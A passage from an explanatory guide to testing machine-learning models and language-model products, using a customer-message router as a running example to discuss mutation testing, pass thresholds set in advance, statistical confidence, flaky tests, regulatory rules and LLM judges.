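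Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, therefore adopt a statistical rule from an earlier tool, DeepCrime, which trains the original and each mutant 20 times. With $A_O$ and $A_M$ as the two sets of accuracies on the tests, the tests detect the fault if

$$\text{effect size}(A_M,A_O)\ge\beta \quad\text{and}\quad p\text{-value}(A_M,A_O)<\alpha$$

The effect size measures how large the difference is, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect. The team chooses the limits $\beta$ and $\alpha$ in advance.

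For example, the router's team could delete half of the account-security messages from the training data. Average accuracy on the held-out set might fall from 90.0% to 89.7%. Single runs vary by about a point, so the rule would not detect the fault. On 400 extra account-security messages, accuracy might fall from 91% to 86%, with runs varying by two points, and the rule would detect the fault. The team would learn that its held-out set contains too few of these messages to reveal the damage.

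Some planted faults make no real difference, so no test could detect them. DeepCrime therefore counts only faults that show up on the training data, where the model should be most sensitive. In an example from *MUFF*, added noise can be detected on the training data once it affects 30% of the examples, but on the test set only from 50%. The test set's score for this type of fault is (1.0 − 0.5)/(1.0 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71.

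The statistical rule reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated DeepCrime's test with differently trained copies of the same models and found that the result for a fault could change. A score of 0.71 is therefore an estimate, and a rise to 0.73 may be due to chance.

Training time is the larger obstacle. If the router takes ten minutes to train, ten planted faults require 220 training runs, or about 37 hours. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed et al., 2026) cites a study that needed more than 123 hours for one small network that recognises handwritten digits. The paper's own method keeps the types of fault that are hard to detect and behave like real ones, which reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6%. Even with that reduction, nobody is likely to retrain a large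 language model 20 times for each fault.

Planting faults directly in the trained network avoids retraining. But these faults don't resemble developers' mistakes, and their effects can be erratic. *MUFF* describes one case in which applying the same random change twice to the same model produced two mutants whose accuracy differed by 44 percentage points. The paper's tool weakens connections more gradually and checks that the results are stable. It generated mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

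### What a team that tests late can learn

Adversarial search and neuron coverage both need a trained model, so for a team's first model they come after training. But as with rewordings, the team can decide beforehand which changes to the input to allow and what counts as a failure.

By June, when complaints prompt the router's team to write its first behavioural test, each measure could answer a different question:

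| Measure | What the team can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | Which lines of the cleaning and queueing code no test has run | Whether the model has learned the right thing |
| Requirement coverage | Which written requirements have no test | Which requirements are missing from the list |
| Neuron coverage | Possibly, whether the test messages lack variety | Whether there are enough tests |
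| Mutation score | Which planted faults the tests would miss | Whether the current model is good enough |

Code coverage and a list of requirements are the easiest places to start. Neuron coverage is hard to justify for the router, because the team can check the variety of the router's messages directly by counting the teams, lengths and writing styles they cover.

A full mutation score may take too much computing time, but the team could plant a single fault that it particularly fears, such as the loss of half the account-security messages. That takes 40 training runs, or less than seven hours. If the tests miss the fault, the team knows which messages to collect next.

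Failures that a search finds in June can also become regression tests for July's model. The team should still repeat the search, because adversarial examples tailored to the old model may not fool the new one, which may have different weaknesses.

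## Setting pass criteria before training and judging varying results

A team testing a model has to decide which scores and failure counts are acceptable. It can decide before training, when it has no score to defend. A held-out test set doesn't include a pass threshold, though some practitioners argue that machine learning teams already decide in advance because the test set exists before the model. Even with a threshold, a score from a few hundred examples is often not enough to tell whether the model has reached it.

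### Whether machine learning is already test-driven

In the blog post *Machine Learning As The Ultimate Test Driven Development*, mikiobraun argues that experienced programmers can often predict from a specification which design will work, but that in machine learning they have to measure because every dataset is different. The post therefore advises teams to start with a test harness, a program that runs any trained model on a test dataset and reports how well it did. In the post's analogy to test-driven development, collected examples of inputs and desired outputs take the place of hand-written unit tests.

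The analogy extends to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. A programmer using TDD could do something similar by writing code that recognises the exact test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

The advice to build the harness first is sound. If the message router's team has one in January, it can try ten ways of cleaning messages in February and score each within minutes. But a held-out set differs from unit tests in ways that matter here.

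Each unit test states a requirement, and the code has to pass all of them. Nobody expects a model to get every held-out example right, so no single example is a requirement. In the post's comparison, passing every test in TDD means that the program works as desired, while evaluation in machine learning is a way to compare approaches. But a comparison can show that one router is better than another even when neither is good enough.

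A good score can also hide rare but serious failures. The rule that reports of stolen accounts must never go to returns applies only if somebody writes it down.

The training examples resemble the tests in TDD more closely than the held-out set does, because the fitting algorithm keeps adjusting the model to reproduce them. The held-out set is more like the tests that a team hides from a coding agent.

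According to mikiobraun, a team needs no expert to judge its solution because "your data will tell you". The team can use the data to measure how often the router is right, but whether 92% is enough depends on the consequences of the router's mistakes. Even with a held-out set, a team can choose its threshold after seeing the score.

### A pass criterion for the router

A team can often work out a threshold without a model, by comparing the time a model would save with the time its mistakes would waste. Suppose staff take 20 seconds to sort a message by hand, and a team that receives a misrouted message loses three minutes. If staff make no mistakes, the router saves time only if it misroutes fewer than one message in nine, so its accuracy must be above 89%. The support manager could reasonably set the threshold at 90%.

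A report of a stolen account that waits in the wrong queue can cost far more than three minutes, so it needs a criterion of its own:

| Part of the criterion | All messages | Reports of stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share that reach the right team | Share that go to returns |
| Dataset | 2,000 random messages from the latest month | 300 separate reports |
| Threshold | At least 90% | Below 1% |
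| Confidence | At most a 2.5% chance of passing a router below the threshold | At most a 5% chance of passing a router at or above the threshold |
| What the router must do | Get at least 1,827 right | Send none to returns |

The last row follows from the others, as the next two parts of this section explain. The team should also write down the date, who may change the criterion, and what happens if the result is unclear.

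The choice of dataset matters as much as the threshold. Training messages should be older than test messages, because in live use the router will receive messages newer than its training data. Roth found that splitting such data at random inflated scores. Labelling errors also affect scores, since even a perfect router would score only about 97% if staff mislabelled 3% of the test messages.

### How many messages settle the question

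A held-out score is an estimate of how often the router would be right on all messages of the same kind. If it gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen messages right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of intervals calculated this way will include the true value. If the router gets 460 out of 500 answers right, its score is 92% and the interval runs from about 89.6% to 94.4%. The 90% threshold lies inside that interval, so the result doesn't settle whether the router is good enough. If it gets 1,840 out of 2,000 right, the score is still 92%, but the interval runs from about 90.8% to 93.2%, so the router passes.

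*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, proposes three verdicts for such results. A system passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if it is all below, and is otherwise "inconclusive". In one example, an agent has to succeed in 85% of its runs and succeeds in 90% of those observed. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and a pass after 200.

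Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the simpler formula for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. It also allows a team to calculate in advance how many right answers it will require. For a threshold $\theta$, the lower end of the interval reaches the threshold when

$$\hat p \ge \theta + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

With $\theta = 0.9$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the right-hand side is about 0.913, so the router needs 1,827 right answers. The size of the test set then determines how often a good router passes:

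| Test messages | Right answers needed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 90% | If it is 92% | If it is 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 464 | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 919 | 2% | 58% | Over 99% |
| 2,000 | 1,827 | 2% | 87% | Over 99% |

With 500 messages, the team would reject a router whose true accuracy is 92% about 70% of the time. It could instead accept any score of 90% or more, but then a router whose true accuracy is 89% would have about an 8% chance of passing, even with 2,000 messages. Whether it is worse to reject a router that is good enough or accept one that isn't depends on the product, and the team can decide that before training too.

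These intervals account only for chance in which messages ended up in the test set, not for wrong labels or for customers writing about new topics next year.

### When the requirement is "never"

No finite test can show that something never happens. If a router sends a share $p$ of stolen-account reports to returns, the chance that a test of $n$ independent reports finds no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

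$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 reports without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To get below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 reports. With one failure in 300, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The reports have to be independent and resemble real ones. A template that combines a few verbs and nouns can easily produce 300 sentences, but they are variations on one sentence, and passing them is weak evidence that a model can handle the rambling complaints that customers send.

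Strict rules also reject good models. A router that truly misroutes one stolen-account report in 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. If its overall accuracy is 92%, its chance of meeting both of the router's criteria is about 0.87 × 0.74, or 64%. A team that adds more criteria will probably need larger test sets, or it will reject more models whose true performance meets all of them.

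### Using the same test set again

The 2% error rate in the table holds for one model tested once. Suppose the team tests 20 routers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 2,000 messages. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets 1,827 or more right is over a third. Routers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers this chance, but a team that picks the top scorer is still choosing partly for luck. In Roth's experiments, choosing between models by their test scores was one of the mistakes that inflated results most.

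The usual solution is to hold out two sets. The team compares models on one, the development set, as often as it likes, and tests on the other only when it has a model it intends to release. If the model fails and the team studies those failures to improve it, the second set becomes a development set too, and the next release needs fresh messages. This is a reason to study individual errors only in the original development set.

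Lowering the threshold after seeing a score has a similar effect. If the team has a good reason to do so, such as new figures for what a misrouted message costs, it should record the old threshold, the new one and the score it had seen.

### Comparing two versions

In July, the team retrains the router and tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 messages. The old version gets 920 right and the new one gets 910. The new version is wrong on 30 messages that the old one gets right, and right on 20 that the old one gets wrong.

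Only the 50 messages on which the versions differ help show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these messages would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. Fifty tosses give 30 or more heads about 10% of the time, so a split of 30 to 20 is weak evidence of a regression. The split would have to reach 32 to 18 for this probability to fall below the conventional limit of 5%.

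That doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. A 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 0.4 percentage points to a loss of 2.4. If retraining had made the router one point worse, with new errors making up 60% of the differences on average, a test of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. The sensible response is to label more messages, because the same proportions on 10,000 messages, 300 newly wrong and 200 newly right, would leave almost no doubt that the new version is worse.

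Counting the differences message by message is more precise than comparing two totals. If the team had treated 920 and 910 as scores from unrelated samples, its interval would have run from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 3.4.

Bhardwaj counts a drop as a regression only if it is both unlikely to be chance and large enough to matter, with the minimum size chosen beforehand. With enough messages, a team can detect a loss of a tenth of a point, which may not be worth delaying a release for. The framework also gives a pass only if the test could have detected a drop of the chosen size. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, which would be the right verdict on the router's 30 and 20.

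The team should still read the 30 newly wrong messages. If eight of them report stolen accounts, the overall comparison is beside the point.

Checking several groups separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the team compares the versions for each of the five support teams, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Bhardwaj uses a standard remedy, the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the results by p-value, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Suppose the p-values are 0.004 for billing, 0.02 for returns, 0.03 for deliveries and more than 0.1 for the other two. The team would report three regressions without the correction but only the one in billing with it, because 0.004 is below 0.01 but 0.02 is above 0.0125. The correction also makes the team miss more real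 regressions, so the team may prefer to leave a critical group such as stolen accounts out of it and tolerate false alarms there.

### Tests that fail by chance

A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. Bhardwaj cites research on large conventional projects where 2% to 16% of test failures were flaky. Programmers treat flakiness as a defect in the test and try to remove it. But products built on language models often sample their replies, so the variation comes from the product itself. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that when a test of such a product fails, a developer may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, chance variation in sampling or a problem in the environment.

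Small failure rates add up across many tests. If each of 100 independent tests passes 98% of the time, the chance that all of them pass is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. If a team requires every test to pass before a release, chance failures would block about seven releases in eight. For the whole set to pass 95% of the time, each test would have to pass about 99.95% of the time.

Many teams rerun a test that fails. The table compares this with running every test ten times, using the same 100 tests. The last column is for a test whose feature has broken and now works only half the time.

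| Rule for passing each test | Chance that 100 healthy tests all pass | Chance that the broken feature's test passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 13% | 50% |
| One run, and a second if the first fails | 96% | 75% |
| At least eight passes in ten runs | 92% | 5% |

Rerunning a failed test gets rid of most false alarms but hides real faults. Running the test ten times and requiring at least eight passes addresses both problems, but takes ten times as much computation. The team should choose the threshold of eight beforehand, for the same reason it should set any other threshold early.

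The router's results vary only when the team retrains it. Suppose repeated training with unchanged code gives an average accuracy of 92%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. A test that fails whenever accuracy drops below 91.6% would raise a false alarm about once in six trainings. Lowering the limit to 90.8% almost eliminates false alarms, but a test of a single training run would then catch a bug that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point only about 4% of the time. If the team instead averages ten runs and sets a limit of about 91.6% for the average, false alarms are just as rare, and the test catches the same bug about 83% of the time.

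A tolerance should therefore come from measured variation. If a developer widens it each time the test fails, the test will eventually accept anything.

Testing an agent that samples its answers takes both more messages and more runs of each message, and one can't replace the other. Suppose an agent handles 20 messages 50 times each, always getting 18 of them right and the other two wrong, so 900 of its 1,000 answers are right. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives a confidence interval of 88% to 92%. But the team has tested only 20 messages, and 18 out of 20 gives an interval of about 70% to 97%. Running one message 50 times measures how reliably the agent handles that message, but not how well it handles messages the team didn't include.

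### Stopping early

Running an agent repeatedly can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per complex run, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The framework's own experiments cost far less, at $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each, so the cost depends heavily on what the agent does.

A team can save runs by stopping once the result is clear, but it needs a rule designed for repeated checks. If it applies an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

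Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, a method from the statistician Abraham Wald. In one example, a success rate of 90% is acceptable and 80% is not. The team accepts a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. After each run it updates a total:

$$\Lambda_k = \Lambda_{k-1} + \begin{cases}\ln(0.8/0.9) \approx -0.118 & \text{if the run succeeds}\\ \ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.693 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

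The total starts at zero. The agent passes when the total falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) \approx -2.25$ and fails when it reaches $\ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.89$. A failure raises the total about six times as much as a success lowers it, because failures are rare for a good agent and twice as common for a bad one. An agent that succeeds every time passes after 20 runs. One early failure delays the pass to run 26, and an agent that fails its first five runs fails the test.

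By the paper's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. The paper's worked example gives 52 and 34, which don't follow from those formulas. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 100, so stopping early saves nearly half the runs. An agent with a true rate close to 85% takes longest, at about 80 runs on average, and could get either verdict.

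Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78% in experiments with five models and three scenarios. This percentage depends on the fixed number used for comparison. The paper's general formula gives 190 runs for this example because it accounts for random variation in two versions of an agent, whereas a comparison with a fixed threshold involves only one version.

The framework can also compare records of how the agent worked, such as which tools it used and in what order. This comparison had an 86% chance of detecting changes that pass-or-fail results had no chance of detecting. A difference in the records is a good warning sign, but an agent that reaches the right answer in a different way hasn't necessarily become worse, so somebody still has to decide whether the change matters.

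Teams can't determine the threshold from statistics either. Huo and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, and that the acceptable failure rate is a matter of judgement in each project.

### Rules that require criteria in advance

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to set pass criteria before testing. These systems include some used in recruitment or credit scoring and some safety components of products such as lifts. Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text of the Act's rules on risk management, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Testing must happen before the system goes on the market or into use.

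This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk system | Article 9 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

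The article doesn't name any metric or number, and it doesn't define what makes a threshold probabilistic. One natural reading is a criterion with a required confidence level, like the router's. "Prior" also seems to mean before the test, not before training. A company could train a model, check its performance on development data, choose a threshold it expects to reach and then run the official test. Under this reading, the company still couldn't change the threshold after the official result, but the requirement is weaker than having to set the threshold before training. The message router is probably not high-risk, so its team would be free to set the threshold before or after training.

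US rules for medical devices come closer to test-first development, at least for updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it applies to sell an AI-enabled device. The plan lists the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

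The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for metrics, statistical tests and "pre-defined acceptance criteria" for each planned change. If an updated model misses its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record it and not implement the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Without this limit, a company could keep retesting until an update passed by luck.

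The same guidance asks manufacturers to keep test data separate from development data and to describe how they will prevent access to the test data. It also asks them to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original helps reveal small losses that accumulate. Five updates that each lower performance by half a point would together lower it by 2.5 points, even if each loss seemed harmless when compared only with the previous version.

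The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that, under this guidance, a change needs a new application if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the acceptance criteria. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers don't have to submit a plan. But once the FDA has authorised one, they must follow it exactly to avoid a new application.

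Under such a plan, an outside body approves the criterion before the updated model exists. The plan covers only later changes, so this does not apply to the original model.

Most manufacturers don't use this option. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who looked at plans from 2023 to 2025 and called the low uptake a "missed opportunity". Some manufacturers may rarely update their models, and others may find it hard to predict the changes they will want, so low uptake doesn't show that they dislike setting criteria early. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans, so more countries may soon offer the option.

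## Testing products built on language models

A company can build the message router without training a model. It can send each message to a supplier's language model with a prompt, which is a written description of the five teams and an instruction to name one. The company writes the prompt, any tools the model can use (such as a function that looks up an order) and the code that handles the model's answers. The supplier trains the model and may update it, sometimes without notice.

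The team no longer has training code to test, but it still needs labelled messages to measure how often the router is right. It can use messages that staff have already sorted, as long as it leaves out any that appear as examples in the prompt.

Using a supplier's model can also change the order of work. A team that trains its own model has to wait for it before running an evaluation, but a supplier's model exists before the project starts. The router's team could therefore write its evaluation first and run it the same day on a one-line prompt.

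### What developers of AI agents test

Hasan and colleagues studied the tests of AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools. They selected 39 frameworks, which developers use to build agents, and 439 applications built on such frameworks. These projects contained almost 127,000 test functions. The researchers read a sample of 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, and recorded the main thing each one tested:

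| Part of the system | Share of framework tests | Share of application tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and other resources, such as databases | 30% | 39% |
| Tools, workflows, outputs and logs, and limits and settings combined | 65% | 76% |
| The language model | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |

According to the paper's summary, tools and workflows account for over 70% of testing effort. In its detailed figures, their share exceeds 70% only for applications, and only when outputs, logs, limits and settings are included. Counting lines of test code instead of tests gives similar shares for tools and models. By comparison, 24% to 30% of testing effort went to the model in the older machine-learning projects that Openja and colleagues studied.

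The figures for applications mostly describe a few large projects. Ten applications contained about 70% of the test functions, and Hasan and colleagues sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests. About 267 of the 382 sampled tests therefore came from those ten projects, and most of the other 429 projects contributed none. The selection also left out projects with little testing, excluding 705 of the 1,144 applications that met the other criteria because they had at most one test file with a standard name.

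Hasan and colleagues found ten patterns in the tests. One test can use several, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Pattern | How it deals with varying output | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assertion | Checks a fixed condition, so it suits code with predictable results | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Parameterised test | Repeats one test with many inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative test | Checks that bad input causes the right error | 27.4% | 22.9% |
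| Test double | Replaces the model or another service with a stand-in | 23.9% | 20.5% |
| Membership test | Looks for a required word or item and ignores the rest | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Mock assertion | Checks how the code called the stand-in | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Snapshot test | Compares output with a stored copy, so any rewording fails | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Value range | Accepts anything between two limits | 3.5% | 6.0% |
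| Hyperparameter control | Turns down the model's randomness | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| DeepEval | Asks another model to score the output | 0% | 1.1% |

DeepEval is a testing tool, and its 1.1% amounts to four tests. Hyperparameter control usually means setting the model's "temperature" to zero to reduce the randomness in its choice of words. This makes answers more repeatable, but Hasan and colleagues cite research showing that the answers can still vary.

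Hasan and colleagues see the heavy use of flexible test patterns as an adaptation to unpredictable models. This explanation fits membership tests of a model's answers, but it is less convincing for parameterised tests, which they found three times as often as an earlier study of conventional projects did. The earlier study covered .NET software, whereas Hasan and colleagues studied Python projects, and Python's popular pytest framework makes parameterised tests easy to write. Most of the tests also covered tools and other ordinary code, whose output may not vary.

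Flexible tests can still fail even when the model's output is correct. One test in the sample gives a real model a text that breaks a ten-word limit, then checks whether the response contains the phrase "exceeding the guardrail limit of fewer than". The test would fail if the model correctly reported the problem in other words.

### Whether prompts are a blind spot

Hasan and colleagues call the lack of prompt tests a critical blind spot. A small change in a prompt's wording or an update to the underlying model can change an agent's behaviour. If hardly any tests cover prompts, developers may learn about the resulting faults from their users.

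The 1% figure probably understates how much developers check their prompts, because Hasan and colleagues counted only functions in Python files whose names begin with "test_". If a team kept 500 example messages in a spreadsheet and scored them with a script called `evaluate.py`, the count would not include that work.

They also assigned each test to a single part of the system. The four DeepEval tests, which score what an agent produced, count as tests of outputs or tools. But an agent can't produce an answer without a prompt, so a bad prompt could also make these tests fail. Frameworks may have few prompts to test, because the developers who use them write their own.

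These objections don't show that the missing checks exist. Huo and colleagues point out that developers can inspect an agent's steps on platforms such as LangSmith, but that these platforms are separate from the usual test suite. Developers therefore rarely turn what they check there into automated tests. Interviews with practitioners also suggest that teams check what their prompts produce, often by hand, but that many have no automated test that fails when a prompt gets worse. Teams are therefore more likely to lack repeatable prompt tests than to leave prompts unchecked.

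### How practitioners evaluate their products

In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom built products on existing models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and relied on their impressions. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers. Thirteen used some form of automated evaluation, but only three had a model score the answers. One participant called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their purposes.

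Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. One asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" Groundedness is how well the source documents support an answer. The cause of such a score could be the prompt, the model, its settings or the search that supplied the documents, and the score doesn't show which. A tester found another team's chatbot patronising, and the team accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it what to change.

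Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and that researchers should support them, not try to replace them. Their argument is more persuasive for finding problems than for comparing versions. Nobody can write a test for a patronising tone before noticing it, but a developer who tries ten messages on Monday and ten others on Tuesday can't tell whether Tuesday's prompt is better. One participant started with informal prompts to learn what to look for, then generated a structured set of answers for users to rate.

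The five practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) described a similar split between quick impressions and slow measurement. At one company, three developers spent an hour or two trying about 100 queries and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Another practitioner said that human reviewers could check the product only about once a month, far less often than the prompt changed.

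Both sets of interviews are small and rely on people's accounts of their own work. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks, which may have favoured people who already cared about evaluation. They also cite a study by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, where only 36% had proper evaluation mechanisms, so the problem isn't limited to companies with few resources.

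In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built products on language models. The most common approach was to explore the product by hand with some goals in mind, and the second most common was unplanned manual testing. Fewer students described scripted tests or automated unit tests. Some teams tested the format of an answer and had people judge the content.

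The 99 reports cover only 21 projects, because each team member wrote one. Students submitted them for their final evaluation in a course that taught and graded testing, which gave them a reason to present their testing favourably. Magalhaes and colleagues don't report how many students used each method, and their results can't show what professionals do.

### A workflow for the router

The router's team can begin by testing its own code with fixed replies in place of the model:

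```python
def route(message, ask_model):
    answer = ask_model(PROMPT + message).strip().lower()
    return answer if answer in TEAMS else "a person"

assert route("Where is it?", lambda p: "Deliveries\n") == "deliveries"
assert route("Where is it?", lambda p: "Probably deliveries") == "a person"
assert route("Where is it?", lambda p: "") == "a person"
```

In live use, `ask_model` calls the supplier's model, but in the tests it returns text the developer has chosen. The tests run in milliseconds, cost nothing and give the same result every time, so a developer could easily write them before the function they test. They would pass even if the prompt were blank, so they can't replace an evaluation with the real model. The fixed replies should include some that the real model has given, or the code may fail on a format the developer didn't expect.

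In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) combined fixed replies with replies from a real model in one conversation. They work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, which sells access to language models. In one test of an assistant for drivers, fixed replies took the conversation through a greeting and a vehicle check. The driver then asked for winter tyres, and the real model had to respond. The test checked the record of the model's actions, not its wording, to see whether it had looked up appointments and booked the right one. A test like this works in several languages because the correct action is the same in each.

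Next, the router's team tests the real model on its evaluation set. It can use the same 2,000 messages and pass criterion it would have used for a trained router, and repeat the runs if the answers vary. It should try prompts on the development set, since rewording a prompt to suit particular messages is another way to overfit.

How to score an answer depends on what the model produces. If the product assigns each message to a team, ordinary code can compare the team name with the correct label. If it also writes a one-sentence summary of each message for the staff, code can check that the summary is short and that any order number in it appears in the message. A person or another model has to judge whether the summary leaves out something important.

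The team should rerun the evaluation after every change to the prompt or the model, and compare the results message by message. Suppose the router gets 1,850 messages right, and the team adds "Refund requests go to billing" to the prompt. The new version gets 1,862 right. It corrects 40 errors but misroutes 28 messages that the old version got right, all from customers who want to return something for a refund. The total shows only a small improvement, but by reading the 28 new errors, the team can see that the prompt needs an exception for returned goods.

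Changing one thing at a time, as van der Maden and colleagues recommend, makes the cause of a change in results easier to find. If the team rewrites the prompt in the same week that it changes models, a gain from one can hide a loss from the other. The team can separate the two effects by running both prompts on both models, if the supplier still offers the old one. Replacing a tool's output with a fixed reply also helps locate a fault. If the router still chooses the wrong team when the developer supplies the correct order details, the order lookup isn't the only problem. To catch updates that the supplier doesn't announce, the team needs to rerun the evaluation on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing.

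The evaluation set usually grows as the team finds new problems, so scores from different months may not be comparable. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a marketing assistant whose set grew from 59 to 133 cases over 38 evaluation runs. The assistant's success rate fell as the cases became harder. To compare two versions, a team has to run both on the same cases.

That product's release check used five measures, including task success, safety and whether answers cited sources when needed. It flagged two builds as bad enough to withdraw. Both would have passed without the citation measure, so a success rate alone would have missed them.

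### When another model does the scoring

A model that scores another model's answers, often called a judge, can score thousands of summaries that nobody has time to check, but it makes mistakes. Hasan and colleagues list known biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing. Vague criteria cause further errors because they leave terms such as "helpful" undefined.

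A judge's error rates affect the score in a way the team can calculate. Let $q$ be the true share of bad summaries, $s$ the share of bad summaries that the judge rejects, and $f$ the share of good ones that it wrongly rejects. The judge will reject a share

$$r = sq + f(1-q)$$

of all summaries. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are bad, and the judge rejects 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It rejects 80 + 90 = 170, so the failure rate looks like 17% when it is really 10%. If the team knows $s$ and $f$ from summaries that people have also scored, it can estimate the true rate:

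$$q = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.17-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 0.10$$

This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a new prompt produces longer summaries, of which 100 are still bad, but the extra length causes the judge to reject only half of the bad ones. It now rejects 50 bad summaries and 90 good ones, so the failure rate appears to fall from 17% to 14% even though the number of bad summaries hasn't changed. People therefore need to score some summaries from the new version too. The team should also keep the judge's model and instructions fixed, because an update to the judge can change the scores by itself.

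When a language model judges which of two answers is better, the team can show it each pair in both orders and, if the verdicts differ, have a person choose. A judge from a different supplier than the product's model may be less biased toward that model's writing. Neither step helps if both models apply the company's rules incorrectly in the same way.

A judge can disagree with another check without being wrong, because the two may detect different problems. In the study of the marketing assistant, agreement between a judge and the automatic release check on 60 cases was only 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The release check caught slow responses and misrouted requests, which the judge couldn't see in the text, and the judge caught poor content that the release check missed.

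Cost is another reason to use ordinary code where possible. Hasan and colleagues cite a price of almost $79 per 1,000 evaluations with a top model in 2025. At that price, judging 2,000 summaries after each of 50 prompt changes would cost about $7,900. Hasan and colleagues suggest using smaller judges, scoring only a sample or running the judge overnight. Some checks don't need a judge. One of the four DeepEval tests uses a model to check whether an answer names a particular company and no other. Simple code could check for that company's name, but ruling out other companies is harder without a list of every company's name.

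### Writing the evaluation first

In evaluation-first development, a team writes example tasks and a way to score them before writing the prompt or agent that must handle them. Kohl and colleagues recommend a version based on TDD that starts from a customer's complaint. The developer uses the record of the failed conversation to write a test that reproduces the problem, then follows the usual TDD steps.

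Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation at the start of a project. For each component, a team would write down the most likely failure, how to detect it and what the team could change in response. The last item addresses the problem that 17 of their participants described, because the team decides how to respond to a bad score before it gets one. One participant said the evaluation tools have to be in place before work on the features begins.

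A good argument against writing the whole evaluation in advance is "criteria drift", in which people change their standards as they see more of a model's output. Lee and Kahng cite research on this by Shankar and colleagues. The router's team might not realise that a summary should mention a customer's threat to cancel until it reads one that doesn't. This favours writing a few cases, improving the prompt and then adding more, much as Beck advises programmers to turn the items on their list into tests one at a time.

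The available figures provide no evidence that teams commonly write the evaluation before the prompt, though none of them measures how many do. Most participants in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues hadn't reached the level of formal evaluation they wanted, and one said that some teams launch without evaluating at all. In the AlphaEval survey of 27 AI companies, seven had no explicit criteria.

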